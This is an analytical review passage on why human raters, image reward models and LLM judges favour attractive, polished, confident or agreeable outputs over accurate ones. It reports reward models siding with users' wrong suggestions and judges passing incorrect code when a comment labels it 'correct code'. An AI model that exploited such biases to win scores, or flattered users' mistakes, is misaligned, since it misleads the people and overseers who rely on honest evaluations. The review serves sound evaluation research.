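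The sample of 47 people is small, and all the faces come from one collection of celebrities and one generator. Some participants may have recognised the celebrities, but they did not rank faces that felt familiar significantly higher, so recognition probably doesn't explain the result.

### A leaderboard simulated from the rankings

Public leaderboards such as LMArena rank image generators by asking users to choose between two images. They convert the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess that is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units:

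expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−rating gap / 400))

Mannering and colleagues replayed their participants' choices as matches between two teams. From each set of four faces, they put the less attractive photograph in one team and the more attractive generated face in the other. The photographs had an average attractiveness rating of 34.1, and the generated faces 67.9. They ran 10,000 simulations with the matches in random order, starting both teams at 1,500 points. The generated faces finished about 124 points ahead on average, which corresponds to winning 67% of matches.

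The reverse selection compared the more attractive photographs with the less attractive generated faces. The photographs led by only about 12 rating points, equivalent to a win rate of 52%. The two tests are not directly comparable, because the attractiveness gap was 9.8 points in this one and 33.8 in the first. When the researchers varied the gap, a group's rating generally rose with its advantage in attractiveness.

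Participants seem to have given photographs little credit for being real. In the reverse selection, the photographs were more attractive on average, yet among participants who ranked by fidelity the result was almost level, with the generated faces about 3 points ahead. The two kinds of image did differ, since an automatic detector gave the generated images a higher average probability of being fake in 87 of the 100 sets. Participants may not have noticed the differences, or may not have considered them part of image quality.

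The 124-point lead may overstate the effect of beauty. A generated face can look unattractive because the generator distorted it, so the more attractive of two generated faces will sometimes also be the better-made one. The 10,000 simulations make the average very precise but add no new people or faces. The researchers describe the teams as constructed scenarios that reveal a possible weakness, not a measurement of any existing leaderboard.

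### More appetising than the photograph

The University of Oxford's *AI-generated food images look tastier than real ones* reports an experiment by Giovanbattista Califano and Charles Spence. They asked 297 participants how appetising they found photographs of food and images of the same foods generated by DALL-E 3. Participants who did not know where the pictures came from rated the generated images as significantly more appetising. Those who knew tended to rate the two kinds equally.

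The researchers suggest that symmetry, gloss, lighting and colour explain the appeal of the generated images. The generator also tended to turn carrots or slices of cake so that they no longer pointed at the viewer, and it sometimes added fries or whipped cream. Extra fries make a picture less faithful to the original photograph, which would matter if a restaurant used the picture to show customers what they would get.

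The labels helped here because they showed participants which version was the photograph. Labels don't help raters who compare two generated images, because both images have the same label.

The advantage of generated food images may not hold for other images or questions. *AI-generated food stimuli match real counterparts in perceived healthiness and calorie content* (2026) reports that its generated images did not match real ones in realism or in people's willingness to eat the food.

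The same problem is more serious in medicine. In *Comparing Facial Attractiveness and Professional Acceptance Between Real and AI-Generated Orthodontic Treatment* (2026), participants found generated pictures of treatment results more attractive than real clinical results and struggled to tell the two apart. An image generator isn't bound by the limits of a patient's jaw, gums or bite, so a patient who chose a treatment from such pictures might expect a result that no orthodontist could achieve.

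### Does easy reading make a claim seem true?

Psychologists have proposed that people judge a claim more likely to be true when it is easy to take in, a quality they call processing fluency. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists several sources of this ease, including strong contrast, readable print or handwriting, clear audio and a familiar accent. Neat formatting and smooth prose could plausibly have the same effect.

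The best evidence comes from studies of repeated statements. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. People rated statements as truer if they had seen them before. After correcting for small studies' tendency to report larger effects, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.37 standard deviations. If the ratings are normally distributed, a repeated statement would receive a higher rating than a new one about 60% of the time.

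Fluency is the leading explanation for this effect, but repetition may also strengthen the links between ideas in memory. Raters also usually read an answer only once, so experiments that change only the appearance of a statement test the effect of polish more directly.

In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students statements of the form "City A is in Country B" in various colours on a white background. The students judged statements true more often when the colour was easy to see, but the effect was only about 0.13 standard deviations.

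In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online experiments with statements in high-contrast and low-contrast text. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them truer. When they combined their data with published studies, Aktepe and Heck found that the effect of contrast looked less robust than psychologists had thought. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) describes the results of such experiments as mixed.

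Hosking and colleagues also compared answers in simple and complex language. By the same calculation as before, crowdworkers caught about 20% of the factual errors in simple answers and 24% in complex ones. That difference is much smaller than the drop from 57% to 9% as the tone went from cautious to assertive. A confident tone therefore seems to matter more than simple language, and ease of reading alone poorly explains the errors that crowdworkers missed in assertive answers.

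### The halo effect

The attractiveness halo effect is the tendency to assume that attractive people have other good qualities, such as intelligence or kindness. Mannering and colleagues suggest that this effect also leads raters to judge a picture as higher quality when the person in it is attractive.

*What is beautiful is still good* (Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) used beauty filters to test the halo effect. The filters made almost everyone seem more attractive and helped the lowest-rated faces most. After filtering, attractiveness was a weaker predictor of how intelligent or trustworthy people seemed. Above a certain level, extra attractiveness appeared to add little to these ratings. If most generated faces are already very attractive, beauty might therefore have less influence on which one a rater prefers. That is only a guess, because the participants were judging people,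 not the quality of pictures.

Something like a halo effect also appears in ratings of text. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, although answering the wrong prompt does not make an answer less accurate. The researchers suspect that raters form a general impression early and let it influence their more specific judgments. If so, a separate accuracy score will still partly reflect what else raters like or dislike about an answer.

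### Generated faces that seem more real than photographs

Raters might also favour generated faces because they look more real. In *AI Hyperrealism* (2023), Miller, Steward and colleagues showed 124 White American adults photographs of White faces mixed with faces from StyleGAN2, an older image generator. Participants judged 65.9% of the generated faces to be human but only 51.1% of the real ones. Those who made the most errors on generated faces tended to be the most confident. When the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment, they found the same effect for White faces but not for others, possibly because about 69% of the generator's training faces were White.

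Attractiveness does not explain this result. Another 610 people rated the same faces on 14 qualities. With the other qualities held constant, participants were less likely to judge a face human if it was attractive or smooth-skinned, and more likely if it was well proportioned or familiar.

The generated faces were also closer to the average than the real ones, but participants did not use this as a clue. As with the average nose, people cannot see the lack of variety by looking at a single face.

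In *Too beautiful to be fake* (2025), Makowski, Te and colleagues found evidence of a different role for attractiveness. They had 150 people rate 109 photographs of faces, then told them that some were AI-generated. All the faces were real, but participants readily judged some fake. According to PsyPost's *Attractiveness shapes beliefs about whether faces are real or AI-generated, study finds*, men were more likely to judge a face real if they found it attractive, while women more often judged both very attractive and very unattractive faces to be real. The conflict with Miller and colleagues' result may come partly from method, since their estimate of attractiveness's effect holds proportions, familiarity and other qualities constant.

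Newer generated faces do not always seem more real than photographs. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) tested 172 people with 20 photographs and 20 faces from Adobe Firefly, a more recent type of generator. Participants judged about 74% of the photographs and 43% of the generated faces to be real. People who reported relying more on skin smoothness were more accurate. However, this experiment also differed from the StyleGAN2 experiment in that participants studied labelled examples first and the faces came from several ethnic groups.

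People can also prefer a face that they recognise as artificial. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (2026), participants rated generated faces as more attractive than real ones, yet told the two apart more often than chance. Polskie Radio reports a similar result from another experiment, in which participants found faces from a newer model less realistic than those from an older one but rated them the most trustworthy. Better detection might therefore not stop raters from choosing the more attractive face.

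### Paid raters and ordinary users

These experiments resemble the work of paid raters fairly closely. Developers also pay contractors to compare outputs that someone else requested, often with little time for each, and these contractors have little reason to spend ten minutes checking an answer they will never use. The evidence that raters miss errors in confident text is therefore directly relevant to preference datasets, although how often they miss them will vary with the task, the pay and the models.

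Ordinary users could be better or worse judges than raters in experiments. They know what they asked for, and an accountant who uses a sales total has a reason to check it. But users may also be less suspicious. Ivory and colleagues point out that participants in detection experiments are on guard because they know that some items are fake, so people may detect fewer fakes in everyday life.

Motivation and knowledge may not stop raters from preferring polish to accuracy. According to Ye and colleagues, people are more likely to judge a repeated claim true even when researchers reward accuracy and even when participants know the relevant facts. Repetition is different from polish, so this is only indirect evidence about users who care whether an answer is right.

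Raters in laboratory comparisons, like voters on leaderboards, choose before they have used the output. An accountant may prefer a script that produces a neat table and discover months later that a row is missing, after a developer has already recorded the choice.

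## Tests of image reward models

Reward models learn from choices like those in the experiments on human raters, so they may learn the raters' preferences for polish. Two audits of image reward models found that they do, to very different degrees. Mannering and colleagues found that scores from five reward models rose as faces became more attractive. Guo and colleagues tested whether reward models could pick the picture that fitted an unflattering request. Some usually did, but HPSv3, the newest of the six they tested, was right less often than chance.

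### Changing one facial feature at a time

Mannering and colleagues began with 100 portraits from CelebA-HQ, the celebrity collection they also used in their experiment on people. Its labels cover 40 attributes, such as "attractive", "young", "chubby" and "wearing hat". For each portrait, they used an image-editing model, a Diffusion Autoencoder, to strengthen or weaken each attribute separately by four random amounts, which gave 16,000 pictures. Each reward model scored the pictures under the caption "a photo of a face", and the researchers correlated the scores with the strength of each edit.

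For four of the five reward models, no attribute correlated more strongly with the score than "attractive". The correlation was 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. For ImageReward it was only 0.30, and narrow eyes, necklaces and bushy eyebrows all correlated slightly more strongly. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in scores that is associated with the edit, which is 46% for HPSv2.1 and 9% for ImageReward.

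One of the researchers' two control models was CLIP, which matches images with captions. "Attractive" was not among the five attributes most strongly correlated with CLIP's scores, which fell slightly as makeup became heavier. Developers built PickScore, MPS and HPSv2.1 by training versions of CLIP further on raters' choices, so those models' preference for attractive faces probably came from that training.

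The other control, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, also showed no clear link with attractiveness. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) explains that its developer trained it to predict people's ratings, from 1 to 10, of how much they liked an image. This casts doubt on Mannering and colleagues' description of it as a model without human preference data. Its result therefore suggests that learning from people's tastes does not always produce a strong preference for attractive faces.

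Mannering and colleagues repeated the test with no caption, with a caption naming the edited attribute, and with a detailed description of each picture written by a language model. The detailed descriptions tended to weaken the correlation with attractiveness, and for ImageReward they removed it. For the other four models, the correlation remained under every kind of caption.

Reward models also differ in the colours, lighting and level of detail they favour. According to *RealGen* (2025), HPSv2 favours red tones and PickScore favours purple. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) reports that PickScore favours dim lighting, simple compositions and muted colours, while a generator trained on HPSv2 scores produced pictures that were too bright, vivid and detailed.

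### Attractiveness, youth and sex

An edit that makes a face more attractive may also change its apparent age or sex, or the picture's quality. PickScore's scores also rose when the researchers edited faces to look younger (0.56) or to wear lipstick (0.51). Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee each edit changed only one thing.

They therefore also tested unedited photographs, mainly with HPSv3, because the other reward models had mostly learned from generated images. The score had a correlation of 0.35 with beauty in SCUT-FBP5500, a set of portraits that people had rated for beauty from 1 to 5, and the same correlation with the "attractive" label in CelebA-HQ. Flaws introduced by editing cannot explain these results, although flattering light might, as in the experiment on people. A correlation of 0.35 means that attractiveness is associated with about 12% of the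 variation in scores.

To compare attributes, the researchers used LASSO regression, which predicts the score from all the labels at once and applies a growing penalty until the weaker predictors drop out. "Attractive" stayed in until the penalty reached 0.63. The next two, wearing a hat and having an oval face, dropped out at 0.25. Since the labels include "young" and "male", "attractive" is unlikely to be just a proxy for either. But people judge attractiveness from many features together, and a label that combines features can stay in the model after each individual feature has dropped out. The tests therefore show that HPSv3 gives higher scores to faces people call attractive, but they don't identify which features are responsible.

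### Requests for unflattering pictures

The noisy, badly lit picture that HPSv3 scored at 0.17 came from a larger test by Guo and colleagues. They took 300 captions of everyday photographs and had a language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, rewrite each one to ask for qualities people normally don't want, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. Image generators then made one picture from each original caption and another from its rewritten version.

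Each reward model scored both pictures against the rewritten prompt. It counted as correct if it gave the higher score to the picture that Qwen judged the better match. The table shows these results alongside the correlations from the face test, and lists who made the choices in each model's training data, mostly following Ma and colleagues' classification.

| Model | Whose choices it learned from | Correlation with "attractive" | Correct on unflattering prompts |
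|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | None | Not tested | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L | None | Outside the top five | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Users of image generators | 0.64 | 85.1% |
| HPS (first version) | Users of image generators | Not tested | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | Recruited raters | 0.30 | 76.2% |
| MPS | Recruited raters | 0.49 | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | Recruited raters | 0.68 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | About two-thirds recruited raters | 0.52 | 38.1% |

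BLIP and CLIP match pictures to captions and were not trained on raters' preferences. The reward models in the first five rows below them all derive from these two families, and all did worse. This suggests that preference training, rather than the difficulty of the prompts, caused most of the errors. The comparison is weaker evidence about HPSv3, which Ma and colleagues built on a different model, Qwen2-VL.

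The two tests rank the models differently. PickScore's scores are closely tied to attractiveness, yet it was right on 85% of the unflattering prompts. A model can favour attractive faces when a caption such as "a photo of a face" doesn't specify how attractive the face should be, and still score an ugly picture highly when the prompt asks for one.

The high accuracy figures for CLIP and BLIP could overstate how well they match pictures to such prompts. The accuracy and F1 scores that Guo and colleagues report for most of the models imply that the unflattering picture was the right answer in nearly every pair. A model that always scored the unflattering picture higher would therefore have done very well without using the prompt.

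Another concern is that the same Qwen model wrote the prompts and judged the pictures. Guo and colleagues compared its judgments with human ones and found a weighted kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2026) found that people could easily judge qualities such as anatomical accuracy, while multimodal language models had much more difficulty learning to judge some of them. Qwen may therefore have mislabelled some pairs.

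Random mistakes in the labels would not explain HPSv3's result, however. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong and a model's true accuracy is a, its measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With a = 0.8 and e = 0.1, for example, this gives 0.74. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, random errors pull the result towards 0.5 but never past it. They could shrink the gap between PickScore and ImageReward, but only errors that systematically went against HPSv3 could turn a score above 0.5 into 0.381.

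### Angry faces

Guo and colleagues also ran a narrower test on emotions. They generated pictures of happy people and edited each one to make the person look angry, afraid or sad, trying to leave everything else unchanged. The reward models scored the happy and edited versions against a prompt for the negative emotion.

HPSv3 gave the higher score to the angry version 19% of the time, to the fearful version 32% and to the sad version 44%. The corresponding figures were 55%, 49% and 77% for ImageReward, and 96%, 79% and 95% for BLIP. In one example from Guo and colleagues' conference slides, HPSv3 scored four versions of the same face at 14.60 for happy, 12.80 for sad, 11.40 for angry and 10.60 for afraid.

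The happy picture was always the original and the others were edits of it, so HPSv3 may have scored the edits lower for small flaws as well as for the emotion. Starting with an angry face and editing it to look happy would help separate the two effects. BLIP's results show that the emotions were usually recognisable in the edited pictures, but they don't show that the edits were as well made as the originals.

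### Grainy photographs and old paintings

For a test on real photographs, Guo and colleagues searched AVA, a dataset from a photography competition website, for pictures with deliberate blur, grain, odd exposure or similar effects. They used language models to help find and filter the photographs and to help write two captions for each of the 2,928 that remained. One caption described the content and the effect, and the other only the content. The researchers used the content-only caption to generate a clean picture of the same subject.

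HPSv3 then scored both pictures against the first caption, which asked for the effect. The clean picture scored 5.90 points higher on average. HPSv3 scores usually range from 0 to 15. The gap was about 8 points for intentional blur and was largest, at 13.2 points, for "analog degradation".

These photographs are an extreme sample because the researchers chose them for qualities they expected HPSv3 to penalize. The 5.90-point gap is therefore weak evidence of how HPSv3 would score ordinary holiday photographs. The comparison is still a fair test of whether HPSv3 favors images that match the caption, because each caption described the photograph and the generated picture omitted part of that description.

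Paintings also scored poorly. Guo and colleagues paired about 10,000 paintings from LAPIS, a dataset of artworks, with captions from a language model, and the paintings' average HPSv3 score was 5.86. That average would rank tenth of twelve if added to Ma and colleagues' table of average scores for 11 image generators, between Hunyuan (8.19) and Stable Diffusion 3 (5.31). Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* scored 1.73, and one landscape from LAPIS scored −4.28.

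The comparison is rough because the generators and the paintings had different prompts. Guo and colleagues used BLIP to check that the captions fitted the paintings. The average match was 0.996, which fell to 0.086 when they shuffled the captions. They conclude that reward models could interpret the paintings but scored them lower for departing from mainstream taste. The BLIP result supports only part of this conclusion. It shows that the captions described the paintings, but HPSv3 is a different model and might still have failed to match an abstract painting to its caption.

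### Fidelity to the prompt and to the world

The tests by Guo and colleagues mainly measure fidelity to the prompt. When a user asks for an angry face and HPSv3 scores a happy one higher, it favours the image that doesn't match the prompt. Neither image is a more accurate picture of the world, since people can be happy or angry.

Although a camera recorded the photographs and a generator invented their competitors, comparing them does not clearly test fidelity to the world, because heavy blur or grain can make a photograph less like the scene the photographer saw. HPSv3's low scores show that being a real photograph does little to raise a picture's score, but not that HPSv3 would score an invented kitchen above an accurate picture of a real one. Neither team ran the direct test, which would compare ordinary, competent photographs with generated pictures under a plain caption. *RealGen* does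 note that real photographs do not always get high preference scores.

The face tests are informative about the world only when many pictures are considered together. If a developer keeps only the highest-scoring faces, the collection will have a larger share of attractive people than the real population, which makes it less natural as a whole even if every face is believable.

### Scores that follow employment statistics

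Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, compared scores with real-world frequencies more directly. They scored sets of pictures that differ mainly in the person's race or gender against prompts that named occupations. For each occupation, they subtracted the average score for pictures of men from the average score for pictures of women, then compared the difference with the share of women in that occupation according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

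The scores correlated with the employment statistics. Pictures of men tended to score higher for occupations in which most workers are men, and pictures of women for those in which most are women. But men also scored higher in a substantial number of occupations with a female majority, while women did not score higher in occupations with a male majority. HPS and ImageReward also ranked pictures of White people highest on average, even when the prompt was an unflattering word such as "dishonest".

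If a developer selects pictures using a score that follows employment statistics, the resulting collection can become less accurate. Suppose 70% of the people in some occupation are women, and a generator's pictures match this share. The developer generates two pictures at a time and keeps the one with the higher score, and the score always favours women for this occupation. The developer will keep a picture of a man only when both pictures show men, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. Women make up 91% of the collection instead of 70%.

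The effect in practice would be weaker, because gender does not determine every score. It was also smaller in pictures with more context, such as a uniform or a workplace. Some of the matched pictures also differed in details such as earrings, facial hair or background, which may account for part of the differences in score.

### What the raters were asked to do

The instructions given to raters are one likely cause of the preference for attractive pictures. Xu and colleagues had ImageReward's raters score each picture for its match with the prompt, fidelity and overall quality before ranking any. Mannering and colleagues suggest that this scoring drew the raters' attention to quality and slowed them down, which would explain why ImageReward had the weakest link with attractiveness. Their experiment on people supports this explanation, since asking about fidelity also reduced the preference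 for attractive faces.

Wu and colleagues told their raters to put an image's appeal before its match to the prompt, which could likewise explain why HPSv2.1 was right on only 56.5% of the unflattering prompts. It may also matter whether the people choosing between images had written the prompts themselves, as Pick-a-Pic's users had. In the table, the two reward models that learned from users of image generators did better on unflattering prompts than the four that learned mainly from recruited raters. Six models are too few to establish that this matters, and they also differ in age and design.

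### How Ma and colleagues filtered the data for HPSv3

Guo and colleagues object to two filters applied to HPSv3's training data. Raters had to match professional artists' choices, and only pairs with strong agreement went into training. Twenty artists judged 600 pairs of images, and between 9 and 19 raters then judged each pair in the main dataset. The 95% threshold for agreement applied to a confidence score, which is not simply the share of raters who agreed. In one example, 8 of 9 raters made the same choice and the confidence score was 98%.

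Ma and colleagues had reason to guard against careless choices. In two examples they give, raters took an average of 9.6 and 5.7 seconds per pair, and the fastest took less than a second. The raters were fairly young, with 89% aged 18 to 40, and Ma and colleagues describe the raters' choices as capturing the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers". The instructions included the line "do not only consider the text and image correlation", which may have led raters to give the prompt less weight.

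These filters cannot be the whole explanation, because they did not cover all the data. HPSv3 was trained on about 1.52 million pairs. About 620,000 of these (41%) came from Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward's dataset and choices made by users of the image generator Midjourney. None of the people who rated those pairs had to pass the artists' test.

Ma and colleagues also filtered the photographs. They collected about 5 million pictures from the internet, scored them with a model that predicts aesthetic appeal, and kept only the top tenth in each category, 57,759 in all. They wanted HPSv3 to learn from these photographs what the best pictures look like. The filter removed almost all the grainy, blurred or dull photographs before any rater could choose one. Plainer photographs entered the training data only through the older dataset, whose raters had instructions to rank badly blurred pictures low.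 This could help explain why HPSv3 scored the deliberately rough photographs so far below the clean pictures.

Ma and colleagues also trained versions of HPSv3 on each of the older datasets alone. Testing those versions on the unflattering prompts would show how much of the problem comes from the new data, but Guo and colleagues tested only the released model.

### The LAION predictor's taste

Ma and colleagues found that the original LAION predictor strongly favoured oil paintings, so they selected photographs with a replacement that they trained on 20,000 images. Stability AI trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on pictures selected by the original predictor. Most of the early preference datasets consist largely of images from Stable Diffusion and related models, so raters were often choosing between pictures that already reflected the predictor's selections.

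Taylor and colleagues traced that taste to a small group of people. About 60% of the predictor's training images came from the photography competition website behind AVA. Another 34% were generated images rated by AI enthusiasts, and the 50 most active raters contributed 87% of those ratings. The remaining 6% were logos rated by 18 volunteers. Christoph Schuhmann, the founder of LAION, built the predictor alone and treated the datasets equally because that suited what he called his "subjective taste".

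Taylor and colleagues found that, among pictures the predictor scored above 6.5, captions mentioned women more often than chance would predict, and men or LGBTQ+ people less often. The predictor also favoured realistic art. It gave scores above 6.5 to 208 of 214 paintings by Édouard Cortès, who painted city streets, but to only 1 of 762 works by Pablo Picasso. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor is closer to a measure of photorealism than of general beauty.

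Aesthetic scores may not always favour polish over realism. The LAION predictor, for example, gives high scores to paintings of streets that are both realistic and polished. A realistic image isn't necessarily accurate, though, since a generated street can look like a photograph but match no real place.

### Are attractive defaults a fault?

A developer could answer that these models were built to predict what people prefer, and they do. HPSv3 matched human choices on 76.9% of the test pairs from its own dataset, while a version of CLIP matched 48.6%, no better than guessing. A developer who replaced HPSv3 with CLIP might therefore satisfy more of the unusual requests but would lose most of the information about what people like. Since most prompts do not ask for ugliness, a model that favours attractive pictures may serve most users well.

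Guo and colleagues accept that the models do what their makers claim, but they object to the task itself, which treats average taste as a standard for everyone. They argue that nearly all the qualities they tested, including dark lighting and negative emotion, are artistic choices, and that even blur can be deliberate. They also worry about what they call "reversed alignment", in which users who keep getting polished pictures learn to stop asking for anything else. Their experiments do not test this prediction.

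In their view, a system can serve both the majority and everyone else. They point to the image generators Nano Banana and GPT-Image, which can produce both conventionally attractive pictures and deliberately rough ones. Mannering and colleagues similarly propose that a face's attractiveness should affect a score only when the prompt asks for it. They also tested a way to correct existing scores.

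The developer's defence is stronger for the face test than for the unflattering prompts. The caption "a photo of a face" doesn't specify how attractive the person should be, so a preference for attractive people doesn't override a request, although it is a problem if the score is supposed to measure image quality. The unflattering prompts stated what the user wanted. Ma and colleagues asked their raters to consider similarity to the prompt, and HPSv3 receives the prompt with the image, so ignoring an explicit request is a failure even by the model's own standard.

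*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model for general appeal, trained on about 5 million votes from the Arena leaderboard covering more than 100 image generators. The model does not explicitly check whether a picture follows the prompt, so its developers score that separately. Neither audit tested this model, so their results may not hold for it.

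## Tests of reward models and model judges for text and code

The answer to a mathematics problem is right or wrong, and so is most code, unlike a picture of an invented face. Researchers can therefore test whether a reward model or model judge scores a polished wrong answer above a plain correct one. They can also compare two answers with the same content but different polish, which shows whether polish affects the score but not whether it can outweigh an error.

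### Changing one feature of an answer

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to change one feature of an answer's style (length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping its content fixed. GPT-4o answered a question and then rewrote its answer to add the feature. In one example, it turned a plain sentence about exercise, blood pressure and weight into a claim about "hemodynamic homeostasis". GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original, because rewriting can also change the wording in other ways.

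Three people compared the answers in 100 pairs for each feature, and four reward models scored the same answers. The table shows how often the people and the models preferred the answer with more of the feature.

| Feature | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists | 89.5% | About the same |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower |
| Flattery | Slightly below people | About 50% |

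Reward models and people both usually preferred lists. Reward models favored padding and vagueness far more than people did. They chose jargon slightly less than half the time, whereas people clearly disliked it. Flattery had more effect on three model judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), which preferred the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, ranging from about 13% for lists to more than half for jargon and vagueness. Some of this disagreement comes from inconsistent human votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement score that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three raters voting at random would be unanimous a quarter of the time and score about 75%. The real scores were 71.9% for length and 74.1% for flattery, so no model could have matched those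 votes closely pair by pair. The overall rates are more informative, since raters favoured the longer answer 33.7% of the time and random votes would have favoured it about half the time. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but the three raters for that test were the researchers.

All four reward models were trained on the same collection of preference data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from it, raters chose the list 65.5% of the time when only one answer was a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. The second figure is much higher than the 20.9% in the experiment. This may be because answers with technical terms in ordinary data often show more expertise, which raters reward. A reward model trained only on the raters' choices may learn to reward partly the terms themselves.

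These results provide little evidence about accuracy, because both versions of an answer should make the same claims, except in the vagueness test, where the vague version tells the reader less. The percentages also measure how often a feature raises the score, not by how much. A reward model that added 0.01 points to every list would score the list higher in every pair that differed only in format, but that bonus would almost never be enough to put a list above a better answer.

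### Plain correct answers against polished wrong ones

RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, tests whether style can outweigh correctness. It pairs correct and incorrect answers to the same prompts, with each answer written in three styles: short, longer, and longer with formatting such as headings and bold type. In the hard part of the test, the correct answer always has the plainer style, and guessing would score 50%.

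*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports hard-part scores for five open reward models. The scores ranged from 44.6%, for a model built on Mistral-7B, to 60.0%, for a newer one built on Qwen3-1.7B, and averaged 52.5%.

A reward model could score near 50% because style skewed its ratings or because it could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. A score clearly below 50%, like the Mistral model's, is better evidence that style was the cause. Liu and colleagues' repair experiment also suggests this. They edited each model's final scoring layer to depend less on features such as length and confidence, without using the benchmark's answer key, and the average score rose to 60.8%. All five models have about 8 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may do better.

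Liu and colleagues also built a test from votes on a public chat leaderboard, using pairs in which style conflicts with the voters' choice. The same reward models matched the voters' choice on only 20% to 51% of these pairs. But the pairs were deliberately chosen to be hard for the models, and nobody checked which answers were accurate. The test therefore shows that the models' preferences differ from the voters', but doesn't measure how often the models are wrong.

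### Hedged answers

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model from 2023 and four recent ones, one of which led a major leaderboard at the time. They used questions with known answers, so they could compare style and correctness directly.

One test added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. A reward model should score a direct correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, which at least warns the reader, and finally a direct wrong answer. All five reward models instead scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

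This resembles the choice between the confident date for the village bridge and the honest report of conflicting records. If hedged answers are wrong more often in ordinary data, marking them down is partly justified when a reward model cannot work out the answer itself. But the preference for direct answers held whether those answers were right or wrong, so it went beyond what the evidence justified.

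Fein and colleagues also added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and recorded which label a reward model scored highest. Ideally, the model would favour high confidence on questions it could answer and low confidence on the rest. The correlation between the preferred label and the model's correctness was 0.35 at best, and zero for the oldest model.

### Long answers and mistaken users

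The preference for long answers has partly reversed in newer reward models. Fein and colleagues compared wrong solutions to school mathematics problems with correct ones of similar length, about 170 to 180 words, and then with correct ones padded to about 480 words. The 2023 reward model could not distinguish correct from wrong solutions of similar length, but it usually chose the correct solution once it was padded. Several newer models chose the short wrong solution more often when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

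This result means it is no longer safe to generalise that reward models give long answers higher scores. It does not contradict Bharadwaj and colleagues' figure of 60.1%, which comes from earlier reward models and everyday questions.

The reward models' tendency to agree with the user was a more serious problem. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a suggested answer from the user. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models favoured agreeing with it 24% to 63% of the time. The 2023 model agreed with 63% of wrong suggestions and 60% of right ones, so whether the user was right made almost no difference. A newer model from the Allen Institute for AI agreed with nearly all the right suggestions, but also with 58% of the wrong ones.

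Accepting a user's mistake changes the answer itself, unlike the flattery in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, which changes the answer's tone.

### Familiar writing styles

A reward model may also favour answers that resemble a particular language model's writing. To test this, Fein and colleagues used ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They measured how predictable each of 4,800 answers was to one of the ten, compared with the median for the other nine. An answer that is unusually predictable to a Qwen model, for instance, reads like Qwen's own writing. They then correlated this relative predictability with the reward.

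The correlations were weak, with an average absolute value of about 0.1. Some were between 0.2 and 0.4, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation in how a reward model ranked the answers. Some styles were correlated with higher rankings and others with lower ones.

This is a preference for or against familiar styles, which is different from a preference for polish. The correlations may also overstate the effect of style. If one model family writes better answers, those answers will earn higher rewards and also sound like that family. Testing the same answer rewritten in several models' styles would separate the effect of style from that of quality.

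### Comments and names in code

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested whether model judges ignore comments and variable names, as they should when judging only whether a program works. For each of five programming languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), they took 200 tasks from beginners' contests, with one correct and one incorrect human solution to each. They removed the original comments and then altered the programs in six ways that did not change their behaviour.

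Six language models, most of them from 2024, read each task and program, reasoned step by step and gave a verdict. They could not run the code. These are GPT-4o's results for Python:

| Alteration | Correct programs passed | Incorrect programs passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| Comment: "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| Comment: an expert wrote this | 84.6% | 39.2% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% |
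| Comment: a beginner wrote this | 79.6% | 29.0% |
| One unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% |
| Comments that misdescribe the code | 60.5% | 17.5% |

The "correct code" comment led every judge to pass more incorrect programs in every language, with increases of 7 to 31 percentage points. A comment that credited an expert had a much smaller and less consistent effect. The average shift from all six alterations was similar across languages, between 7.4 and 8.0 points.

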